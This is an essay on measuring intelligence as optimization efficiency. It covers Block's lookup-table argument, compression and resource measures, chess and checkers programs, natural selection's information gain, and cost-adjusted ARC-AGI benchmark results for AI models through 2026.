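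For systems that create their own methods, current scores may correlate weakly because each system has had different practice. Their learning speeds could still correlate strongly, which is a reason to add up learning speeds instead of skills. An evaluator also can't take the correlation r from human test results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that such correlations depend on the population tested, and that adding many copies of one specialized program can change them dramatically.

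### What counts as unseen

Measuring transfer requires problems that are new to both the system and its developers. Such problems are hard to find for a language model trained on most published text. The developers haven't read all of that text, so a problem they have never seen may still be in it. The text may also include the same problem with different names, or a worked solution to a similar one, and a search for identical passages would miss these.

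Keeping problems private prevents exact copies, but a new puzzle can still depend on a trick that appears in hundreds of textbooks. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a better test because nobody can have published the answer, although most of the steps in a proof may already be in print. Novelty therefore comes in degrees. Generalization difficulty expresses this well in principle, since it measures how much of the solution is missing given everything the system started with, but nobody can calculate it in practice.

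Before calling a problem unseen, an evaluator using Chollet's measure also has to decide when the system starts. If the system is the finished model, everything it learned from its training text counts as priors. When that text supplies 900 of the 1,000 bits in a solution, GD can't exceed 0.1. If the system is the untrained network, the same 900 bits count as experience and GD could be much higher. A similar question arises when evaluating people, because an educated adult who solves a new kind of puzzle may be using a method that someone else invented centuries ago.

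## Lookup tables and brute-force search

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores the answer to every possible question. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it answered. The machine is a hard case for Yudkowsky's definition because, under that definition, it differs from a person who answers equally well only in the resources it uses.

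### Block's argument

Block was asking what it takes to think or reason at all, not how to rank one mind above another. His target was the view that anything is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a person types. He argued against it in five steps:

- People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, since English has finitely many words.
- A large and clever team could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly.
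- A very simple machine could use the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.
- This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
- It is still not intelligent. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and gave its programmers the credit for every clever remark.

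He concluded that sensible replies are not enough, and that the processing behind them also matters.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Block supported it with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. Jones's games are no evidence of his intelligence, because they only echo someone else's. But Block added that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, because it would still do only the most elementary processing. An accidental table also takes no work to build, so counting the resources used to build it can't explain Block's verdict, although counting its storage might. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

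Legg and Hutter rejected the last step. Υ measures only results, so they "simply do not care" whether those come from a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers. If each round has finitely many possible observations and rewards, a Block machine can score as close to the maximum Υ as one likes. A finite table can record AIXI's moves for the first m rounds, and because AIXI's total expected reward is finite, the share it earns after round m shrinks toward zero as m grows. Nobody could fill in that table, since AIXI isn't computable, but Block's argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

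### The size of the table

Block estimated the size of his table from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 of these sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that this size disqualifies the machine. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. On this view, a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without such an explosion.

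Block had three answers. First, he argued that adding a condition on internal processing concedes his main point. Second, he asked whether a system has to avoid the explosion or only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, his machine might qualify, given a smaller vocabulary and some tricks for saving memory. If it isn't, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone the explosion. Third, he considered the condition ad hoc and offered another counterexample, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. Its work need not explode as the conversation gets longer, but Block thought it would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking.

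These answers weaken Yudkowsky's definition less than Dennett's, because Yudkowsky always counted resources, though an observer would have to measure the machine's memory as well as read its replies. He also doesn't need a line between avoiding an explosion and postponing one, because he wanted a quantity instead of a yes or no. The particle simulator would have to track something like 10²⁸ atoms to match one brain, so it would score very badly. A computer that worked from a theory of the person's psychology might use no more resources than the person, in which case efficiency wouldn't distinguish them. Yudkowsky could accept that result, since his definition isn't about whether a system really thinks.

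Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, pointed out that Block's machine grows exponentially in size with the length of the conversation, although finding an entry takes little work. He therefore asked for sensible replies without exponentially growing storage, and argued that a judge can check this from the conversation alone, given a physical limit on storage. If one could store a bit in every region 10⁻³⁵ meters across, the part of the universe that can affect any one place would hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. Written English carries about one bit per character, so there are more possible conversations of 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech) than there are bits to store them.

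A smaller machine might have stored only the conversations that a particular judge happens to start. Shieber relied on random sampling to rule this out. If a machine replies sensibly in three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is below about 1 in 10²⁷.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit on how long a conversation a lookup table could cover from about 37 seconds to 27 by allowing for the time signals take to cross a huge memory. With a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimeter, a ball of memory two miles across could hold the replies for only 5.6 seconds of talk, or about 19 words. Shieber grants that such a machine is logically possible, which is all Block's argument needs. But if a machine talks sensibly for several minutes,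 we can rule out that it uses a complete table.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that people who think no program could pass a test of fixed length are implicitly making a claim about computational resources. A large enough lookup table could pass any such test, so they must mean that no program of feasible size and speed could.

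In 1998, David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed adding a requirement to the Turing test. As Legg and Hutter describe it, the machine must also have a compressed representation of the subject, which excludes a plain lookup table. The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006 as a contest to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, similarly counts the size of the decompression program in each contestant's total, so hiding the text inside the program does not reduce the total.

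### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures compression with a formula:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C.

C is the length in bits of the whole system, including its program and data. N is the number of independent outputs it can produce, where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A pseudo-random number generator scores about zero because each of its outputs determines the next.

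Choi applies this to a version of Block's machine with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a stored response for every possible conversation of 100 words. The table has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each. The logarithm of N is also about 1,300, so the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Most of these word sequences are gibberish. At Shieber's rate of five bits per word, the table would have about 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the density would still be practically zero.

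A multiplication table up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and takes at least 70,000 bits, so its density is at most 0.0002. (Choi gives 0.00005, apparently from a base-10 logarithm.) The rules of long multiplication plus a single-digit table take about 800 bits. Their density is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.17 for 20-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with length because the same rules always apply. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if the number of its outputs can grow without limit while its description stays fixed. A circuit that adds numbers of a set width doesn't qualify, since wider numbers require more circuitry.

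How the density grows is more informative than its value. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, which is higher than that of long multiplication until the numbers have about 30 digits. It also scores far higher than a human brain, which Choi credits with about 10¹⁴ bits of storage. The formula has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's preference ordering. It doesn't depend on whether outputs are correct, so a program that reliably multiplied wrongly could score as high as one that multiplied correctly.

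Choi's measure also leaves out running time and working memory. A program of a few lines can find the shortest route through a set of cities by checking every route. With 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion routes, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. By Choi's criterion, this program knows how to find routes, and it has a higher density than a well-designed route planner that gives the same answers but takes more code. Choi accepts that storing ready-made results makes a system faster but lowers its density, and that people take speed as a sign of intelligence.

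### Charging for storage and time

An evaluator who wants to penalize both lookup tables and brute-force search has to count both storage and time, because a large table can be quick to read and a slow search can need only a short program.

Suppose three systems always give the same answers. A table takes up 2³⁰ bits, and a computer finds an entry in 30 steps by following 30 yes-or-no branches. A brute-force program is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2⁶⁰ steps. A clever program is 5,000 bits long and runs for 2²⁰ steps. In each row below, the lowest figure wins:

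| Charge | Table | Brute force | Clever program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 1.07 billion | **1,000** | 5,000 |
| Steps | **30** | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.05 million |
| Length + log₂ of steps | 1.07 billion | **1,060** | 5,020 |
| Length × steps | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | **5.2 × 10⁹** |

Adding the logarithm of the time, as Levin's Kt does, hardly changes the ranking by length. The brute-force program runs a trillion times as long as the clever one, which adds only 40 to its total, while the clever program's extra code adds 4,000. Multiplying length by time puts the clever program first, though the table's product is only about six times as large. If the computer could read an entry in one step, the table would come first.

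The evaluator can make any of the three systems rank first by changing the exchange rate between length and time. If each doubling of time counts as much as c bits of length, the brute-force program ranks first when c is below 100, the clever program when c is between 100 and about 71 million, and the table when c is higher. Kt sets c at 1. Yudkowsky's partial ordering avoids the exchange rate but leaves all three systems unranked, because in each pair one system is shorter and the other is faster.

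The two ways of combining length and time suit different purposes. Levin added the logarithm of time to length because the sum reflects how long it would take to find the answer without already having the program. Someone who doesn't know which program to use can run all of them in turn, giving each one half as much time for every extra bit of length. A program of L bits that needs T steps then finishes after roughly 2^L × T steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is L + log₂ T. Length multiplied by steps is closer to the cost of renting a computer's memory while the program runs. That product is more relevant to someone who already has all three systems and wants to use one of them, although it leaves out working memory.

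Measuring energy is another way to combine storage and time, since machines use energy to read and erase bits. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a toy example in which one agent learns a rule and another memorizes a table of four cases. Both get every training case right. Assuming the table needs three erasures per trial and the rule needs two, the rule learner is 50% more efficient. The difference is larger in 1,000 other environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, where the rule learner's average success is 1.00 and the table's is 0.54. With tables this small, testing the two agents on new cases reveals more about them than measuring their energy use.

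The exchange rate matters less as problems grow. Suppose the questions become 10 bits longer, so that the table needs 2⁴⁰ bits and the brute-force program 2⁷⁰ steps. The clever program stays the same length, and if its running time rises with the square of the question's length, it takes less than twice as long as before. When the evaluator multiplies length by steps, the clever program's lead over the table grows from sixfold to about 4,700-fold. Under Kt, the brute-force program stays ahead of the clever one until the questions are about 4,000 bits longer than they were originally. But for any fixed exchange rate, the clever program comes first once the questions are long enough.

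### Chess on a fixed board

Nobody plays chess on ever-larger boards, so how much a program must grow with the board can't settle how to rank chess programs. Choi counts a chess engine as knowing chess because a fixed program could handle a board of any size. Deep Blue wouldn't meet that standard because its designers built the 64 squares into its chips, so a bigger board would have required more circuitry, as with the adder.

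IBM estimated that Kasparov searched about three positions a second, while Deep Blue searched 200 million. Deep Blue narrowly won their 1997 match, 3½ to 2½. If their moves were equally good and each position counts as one candidate, Kasparov achieved log₂(200,000,000 / 3), or about 26, more bits of optimization beyond blind search than Deep Blue did.

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that chess could largely be reduced to brute-force search, and gave Deep Blue as their example. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, later relied much less on search. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

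AlphaZero looks a thousand times as efficient as Stockfish if we count the positions each program searched, but it did far more computation on each one. Its neural network needed roughly 1.5 billion multiplications to judge a position. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and used about 2,000 processor cycles per position, if each core ran at 3 billion cycles a second. Even if Stockfish did ten calculations per cycle, AlphaZero did dozens of times as much arithmetic per second, which its special-purpose chips made practical. Which program was more efficient therefore depends on whether we count positions or arithmetic, even though both are measures of computation.

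Other networks play chess without searching ahead. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained one with 270 million parameters to score each legal move directly. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is about grandmaster level. The network learned from some 15 billion move scores that Stockfish had already produced by searching. At a twentieth of a second each, those scores would take a single processor about 24 years to produce.

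The network is still far too small to be a lookup table. At 32 bits per parameter, it takes up less than 10 billion bits, while chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Even a table with one bit per position would be more than 10³⁴ times as large. The network must therefore use regularities that many positions share, which is the kind of compression Dowe and Hájek asked for.

### Solved checkers

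Checkers is small enough that much of it can be solved with a lookup table. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers had started on the problem in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations because the researchers could skip every position that careful play avoids.

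The team combined search with a table of results for every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. The search only had to connect the opening to those positions. The table took up 237 gigabytes, about a thirtieth of the space a plain list of wins, losses and draws would take. Real tables can thus be partly compressed, and evaluators can't always sort systems neatly into those that store answers and those that work them out.

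A program that uses this proof never loses from the standard starting position. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years. Their results were similar, so a comparison of their efficiency depends almost entirely on resources. The database takes up about 2 × 10¹² bits, and Choi estimates that a human brain stores about 50 times as much. The database therefore uses less storage than Tinsley if his whole brain is counted toward checkers. But Tinsley also used that brain to work as a mathematics professor and a preacher, while the database is useful only for checkers.

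## Natural selection as a test of the definition

Natural selection is a powerful optimizer that works across domains. It produced bees, beavers and people, while a checkers database is useful only for checkers. The definition can therefore rank people above natural selection only on efficiency, meaning optimization power per unit of resources.

Yudkowsky wanted a definition that ranks humans as more intelligent than natural selection. He wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that without some account of resources, natural selection would look as intelligent as humans. Since he chose the ranking before the formula, getting that ranking is weak evidence that the definition is right. The case is more useful for checking whether the proposed formulas produce the ranking at all.

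### Why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky used standard results from population genetics to estimate how a beneficial mutation spreads. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more children has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, because bad luck usually eliminates it while it is rare. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. If it dies out, the same copying error may not happen again for a hundred generations, even in a population of a million.

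Designs with interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%, so A has to become common before B is likely to spread. A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can make one part to work with another that doesn't exist yet. People can also copy each other's inventions, whereas foxes can't copy a new venom that evolves in snakes.

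*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes part of the contrast between human engineers and natural selection as simulation versus playing everything out in reality. An engineer can reject a bad bridge on paper, but natural selection has to build each organism and let it live or die. This matters under the definition because testing a design on paper usually takes far fewer resources than building it.

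Yudkowsky's claim that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far surpass biology is an extrapolation, but there is some evidence from shorter periods. He says human knowledge began accumulating rapidly about 400 years ago. That is roughly 20 human generations, in which a mutation with a 3% advantage becomes only about 1.8 times as common. In that time, engineers developed rockets, transistors and nuclear power plants, although they still can't build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly.

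Engineers don't outperform natural selection in every domain, even over short periods. Bacteria often evolve resistance to an antibiotic within a few years of its introduction, and developing a replacement usually takes longer. The comparison also gives engineers a head start, because they begin with human brains, whereas natural selection began with simple replicators. If we counted the resources that went into evolving those brains, the engineers would have used up their 3.85 billion years before they started designing.

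### Near zero or very high

Suppose natural selection has tried 10⁴⁴ candidates and put 100 million bits of optimization into the human genome. An engineer builds ten trial designs and gets 1,000 bits. The two formulas from earlier give opposite rankings:

| Measure | Natural selection | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Candidates tried | 10⁴⁴ | 10 |
| Bits per candidate | 10⁻³⁶ | 100 |
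| Bits beyond blind search | About 100 million | 997 |

Natural selection's optimization power divided by the resources it used is practically zero. Counting other species hardly helps, since ten million species with 100 million bits each, none of them shared, would still give only 10⁻²⁹ bits per candidate. But natural selection does far better than blind search, in which the best of 10⁴⁴ random draws would average only about 147 bits.

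That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 100 million. Blind search could achieve only 147 bits, and 74 fully specified DNA bases contain more than that. Humans have at least 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a single bit of selected information in each would total more than a hundred times that limit.

Natural selection scores high mostly because it keeps partial successes. If the 100 million bits consist of 50 million bases that each affect fitness independently, a simple program could change one base at a time and keep every improvement. It would need at most 150 million tries, so natural selection, with 10⁴⁴ tries, would be about 119 bits worse than this program.

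Comparing natural selection with the simple program is too harsh, because it assumes that one try is enough to tell whether a change helps. An organism with a useful mutation may die by accident, and the effect of one base can depend on others, which biologists call epistasis. The right comparison lies somewhere between blind search and the simple program, and natural selection's score could be very high or negative depending on where in that range it falls.

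Epistasis also makes it hard to know how many bits a genome contains. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) starts with a simple count. The human genome takes about 700 megabytes to store, and changes to at least 7% of it tend to reduce fitness, which gives at least 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits.

They explain why this count is unreliable, using a model in which every base affects the contribution of every other. A genome of 5 million bases starts random and evolves until no single change can improve it, which takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further single change is harmful, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though selection left almost all of the bases unchanged.

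Yudkowsky's measure gives a very different figure of about 25 bits. In this model, a genome's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbors, so the final genome only has to be better than the 15 million others that differ from it by one base. If each base affected fitness independently, evolution would reach the single best genome and score all 10 million bits. Natural selection's score therefore depends heavily on how smooth the fitness landscape is, which was Legg's objection to counting bits.

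### How fast selection gains information

Biologists measured evolution in bits long before Yudkowsky. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the substitutional load, the loss of fitness in a population while a better gene variant replaces an older one. His estimate of the load, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that the ancestors of higher animals had gained roughly 100 million bits in 500 million years.

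Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per couple. The limit is one bit with four offspring and three bits with 16. Worden counts only information that shows up in the organism. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue.

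Typical rates would be far below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits are very unlikely to appear together by chance, so he divides the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation. This estimate leaves out the time useful variants take to arise.

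In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to use such a limit to calculate the maximum size of the meaningful part of a genome. He assumed that mammals get about one bit of selection per generation, that copying errors affect one base in 100 million, and that eliminating each harmful mutation takes one death. He concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. But his simulation of a sexually reproducing population didn't match this calculation, and another programmer's version suggested that the whole human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but still trusted the biologists' broader view that evolution is slow.

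Sex makes the difference because it shuffles mutations into new combinations. Some offspring get an unusually large number of harmful ones, so a single death removes many at once. In 1999, the physicist David MacKay modeled a genome as G positions, each good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains at most about one good position per generation if only mutation produces variety, but on the order of √G with sex.

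Among random genomes with 100 million positions, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of 5,000. Keeping the fitter half raises the average number of good positions by about 4,000. Without sex, the survivors' descendants would be much more alike, but recombination restores most of the variety and allows another large gain in the next generation.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) that counting good positions is not the same as measuring the order gained in the frequencies of gene variants. He was right about the first generation, where the gain is worth only 2.2 bits by his measure because about 21% of random genomes have at least 4,000 more good positions than average. But if the gains continued at that pace for a thousand generations, 54% of the positions would be good. A genome that good is worth about 460,000 bits, or 460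 per generation, and measuring the change in frequencies gives the same figure. In MacKay's model, sex therefore exceeds the one-bit limit even by Yudkowsky's standard.

Worden considers MacKay's model irrelevant to real species because fitness is not a sum of small independent contributions. A protein has to fold correctly, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so he thinks fitness is more like a product. Multiplication alone doesn't refute the model, because only the ranking matters when the fitter half survives, and multiplying positive factors gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The objection is much stronger for parts that are useless without each other, since recombination can separate them.

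Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The neutral probabilities serve as the baseline measure. The maximum gain per generation is

k × N × C bits,

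where N is the population size and k is the number of parents per offspring that selection acts on, normally one without sex and up to two with it. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce because of their genes. It equals 1 if half the population has no offspring and the other half shares reproduction equally.

The earlier limits allowed about one bit per unit of C, and this one allows up to N times as much. Selection approaches the higher limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. To guarantee that a new variant takes over, selection would have to let only its carrier reproduce, and each bit gained would take a full unit of C. Weak selection makes the variant slightly more likely to take over, without forcing this to happen quickly.

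Many slight shifts can add up. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 had 1,000 positions with two variants each, and selection contributed only 0.088 bits at each position but 88 bits in total. With an effective population of 10,000, k equal to 2 and C equal to 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that comes to 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

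Much of the selection in any generation only removes new copying errors and adds no new information. The number of bits selection adds per generation therefore falls as a genome approaches the most information it can maintain, even if selection works exactly as before.

### Evolution that improves its own search

Yudkowsky's calculations about single mutations may underrate natural selection because selection has changed how it searches. Sex is the best-known such change. Others include transposons (stretches of DNA that move around the genome) and mechanisms that raise the mutation rate under stress. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can learn from past experience in much the same formal sense as a learning algorithm.

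In *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins calls asexual evolution nature's first learning algorithm and sexual evolution its second. Sexual evolution can put much more information into the genome, but only if that information is spread over many genes, as in the simulation with 1,000 positions.

A commenter on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* argued that mutation moves from one genome to a close neighbor, whereas mixing two parents' genomes can jump to a distant combination, so evolution is not as slow as Yudkowsky kept saying. Yudkowsky replied that he based his estimate on how long evolution had taken on Earth, not on a calculation. This is a good reply about total time, because the historical record already includes whatever sex contributed.

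He also had a more general answer, based on his distinction between the object level, where he put butterflies and cats, and the meta level, where he put natural selection and sexual recombination. On this view, sex changed the optimizer itself, so asexual and sexual populations have different performance curves. Evolution can therefore become a better optimizer without any planning, and a single score for "evolution" averages over several search methods.

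The two levels are not completely separate, because when a peahen chooses a mate, her brain helps determine which genes spread. Yudkowsky had described animal brains before humans as pieces in the game of optimization, not players, but sexual selection gives them some part in it. Natural selection still scores far below the engineer on the quotient, since even a ten-thousandfold improvement is tiny beside the engineer's lead of 10³⁸.

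### Efficient humans from an inefficient process

Evolution can be inefficient even though it produced efficient humans, because a wasteful search can find a design that is efficient to run. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this pattern. *My Naturalistic Awakening* distinguishes the search from the design in people, since natural selection made their brains but not their thoughts.

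A person can gain information by reading much faster than a population can through selection. At about one bit per character, a page of 2,000 characters contains about 2,000 bits, which someone can read in a few minutes. If selection is limited to one bit per generation, a human population would need about 40,000 years to gain as much. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, similarly argues that learning lets organisms overcome the limit on how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome.

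Human abilities may also have required little new design. Worden notes that animal brains have evolved for more than 500 million years, while the human brain's rapid growth took only about 2 million. From his speed limit, he concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. If he is right, the difference in ability between apes and humans is better evidence of how much a small change in a brain can do than of how well selection searches.

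Another problem with judging evolution by its one known success is that people can judge it only from a planet where it produced them. Yudkowsky accepted that simulated evolution would eventually produce AI, but imagined that it might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. If most planets with life never produce intelligence, a fair count of the resources evolution used would include those planets, just as a fair count for a company would include the firms whose bankruptcies taught it what to avoid.

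Engineers sometimes compare the finished designs instead. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* is a plan to study how much performance per unit of energy or mass engineers get from the first designs that match evolution's best, and how long they then take to find more efficient ones. A butterfly might do very well on performance per unit of energy or mass, no matter how wasteful the search that produced it was.

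### Years, generations, organisms and energy

Suppose populations of a billion bacteria and 10,000 elephants each gain one bit per generation. A generation takes an hour for the bacteria and 25 years for the elephants. A bacterium uses about a trillionth of a watt, and an elephant uses about 2,000 watts.

| Resource | Bits per unit, bacteria | Bits per unit, elephants |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,760 | 0.04 |
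| Generation | 1 | 1 |
| Organism | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Joule | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The bacteria are far more efficient in time and energy, but the elephants need far fewer organisms. Measured by generations, the two populations are equally efficient. Someone who wants results soon would count years, while a plant breeder with room for only a few hundred plants would count organisms.

The limit of Hledík and colleagues also looks less impressive per organism. Doubling the population doubles the maximum number of bits per generation but leaves the maximum per organism unchanged. In their human example, 600 bits per generation is only 0.06 bits for each of the 10,000 individuals.

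Energy is harder to assign to natural selection. An elephant eats to stay alive, and it would eat just as much if natural selection had no effect on its descendants. If we count all its food, natural selection uses an enormous amount of energy. If we count only the extra energy that selection requires, the amount may be close to zero, and dividing optimization power by it would make natural selection look almost infinitely efficient.

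## Efficiency scores for current AI systems

The resources an AI model uses to answer a question are easier to count than those evolution used to produce an elephant's genome, because providers bill for each answer and engineers can measure how much power a machine draws. Since late 2024, several testing organizations have published costs alongside scores.

### Puzzle scores with prices

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is now a series of three tests, ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, runs them. The first two consist of grid puzzles. For example, three input grids might each show several blue shapes on a black background, and the matching outputs might show the same shapes with the largest in red.

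*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried version 1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. It also reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each version 2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The average test-taker on version 2 scored 60%, however, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

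Results began to include costs in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was tested on version 1 of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% at about $27 a puzzle, and 87.5% with more computation. The second run used about 172 times as much computation, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix, so it would have cost roughly $4,600 a puzzle at the same rate. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. ARC Prize then required every reported score to include its cost, though it called cost only a starting point for measuring efficiency.

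| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, smaller run | 75.7% | $27 |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, larger run | 87.5% | About $4,600 |
| 1 | 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| 1 | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| 1 | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| 2 | June 2025 | o3-pro | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| 2 | June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
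| 2 | December 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 2 | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

GPT-5's result comes from The Decoder, and Opus 4.8's results come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. At its lowest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 slightly beat o3's larger run at about one seven-thousandth of the cost. In ARC Prize's June 2025 figures for version 2, o3-pro cost nine times as much as o3 but scored lower, 4.9% against 6.5%. By December, the leading commercial model had reached 37.6% for $2.20 (ARC Prize, 2025).

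The newest models score close to the maximum on both versions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all tested in November 2026, at 98.5% on version 1. On version 2 they scored 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8%, respectively. The list doesn't include costs, which are the main thing left to compare when three models tie on version 1.

ARC Prize also holds a contest that limits each entrant's computation to a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. This is close to Yudkowsky's fallback of ranking systems at equal resources, since entrants with the same budget compete on score alone. The winning score on version 2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

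### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win. Each game has several levels, which combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC Prize has published 25 games and kept back 110, half for its own evaluations and half for the contest.

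The test scores a player by the number of actions used on each completed level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, compares this number with a human baseline:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Here a is the number of actions the player takes, and h is roughly the median number for people playing the game for the first time. If people take 10 actions on a level, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight within a game, and the overall score is the average over all the games.

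Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes wasted actions, but the cap gives almost no credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. A player gets the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer. In one set of games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer on average, according to R&D World, and most of that saving did not raise its score. A system that scores near 100% is therefore at least roughly as efficient as a person, but the score doesn't measure how much more efficient it is.

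*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions a system takes in the game, which leaves out computation. Legg and Hutter's measure leaves it out too. Because ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in trials, it is closer to Chollet's formal measure, which counts experience but not computation, than to Yudkowsky's definition.

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has had human players who finished it. At launch, the best AI model scored 0.50%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the next OpenAI and Anthropic models ARC Prize tested. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

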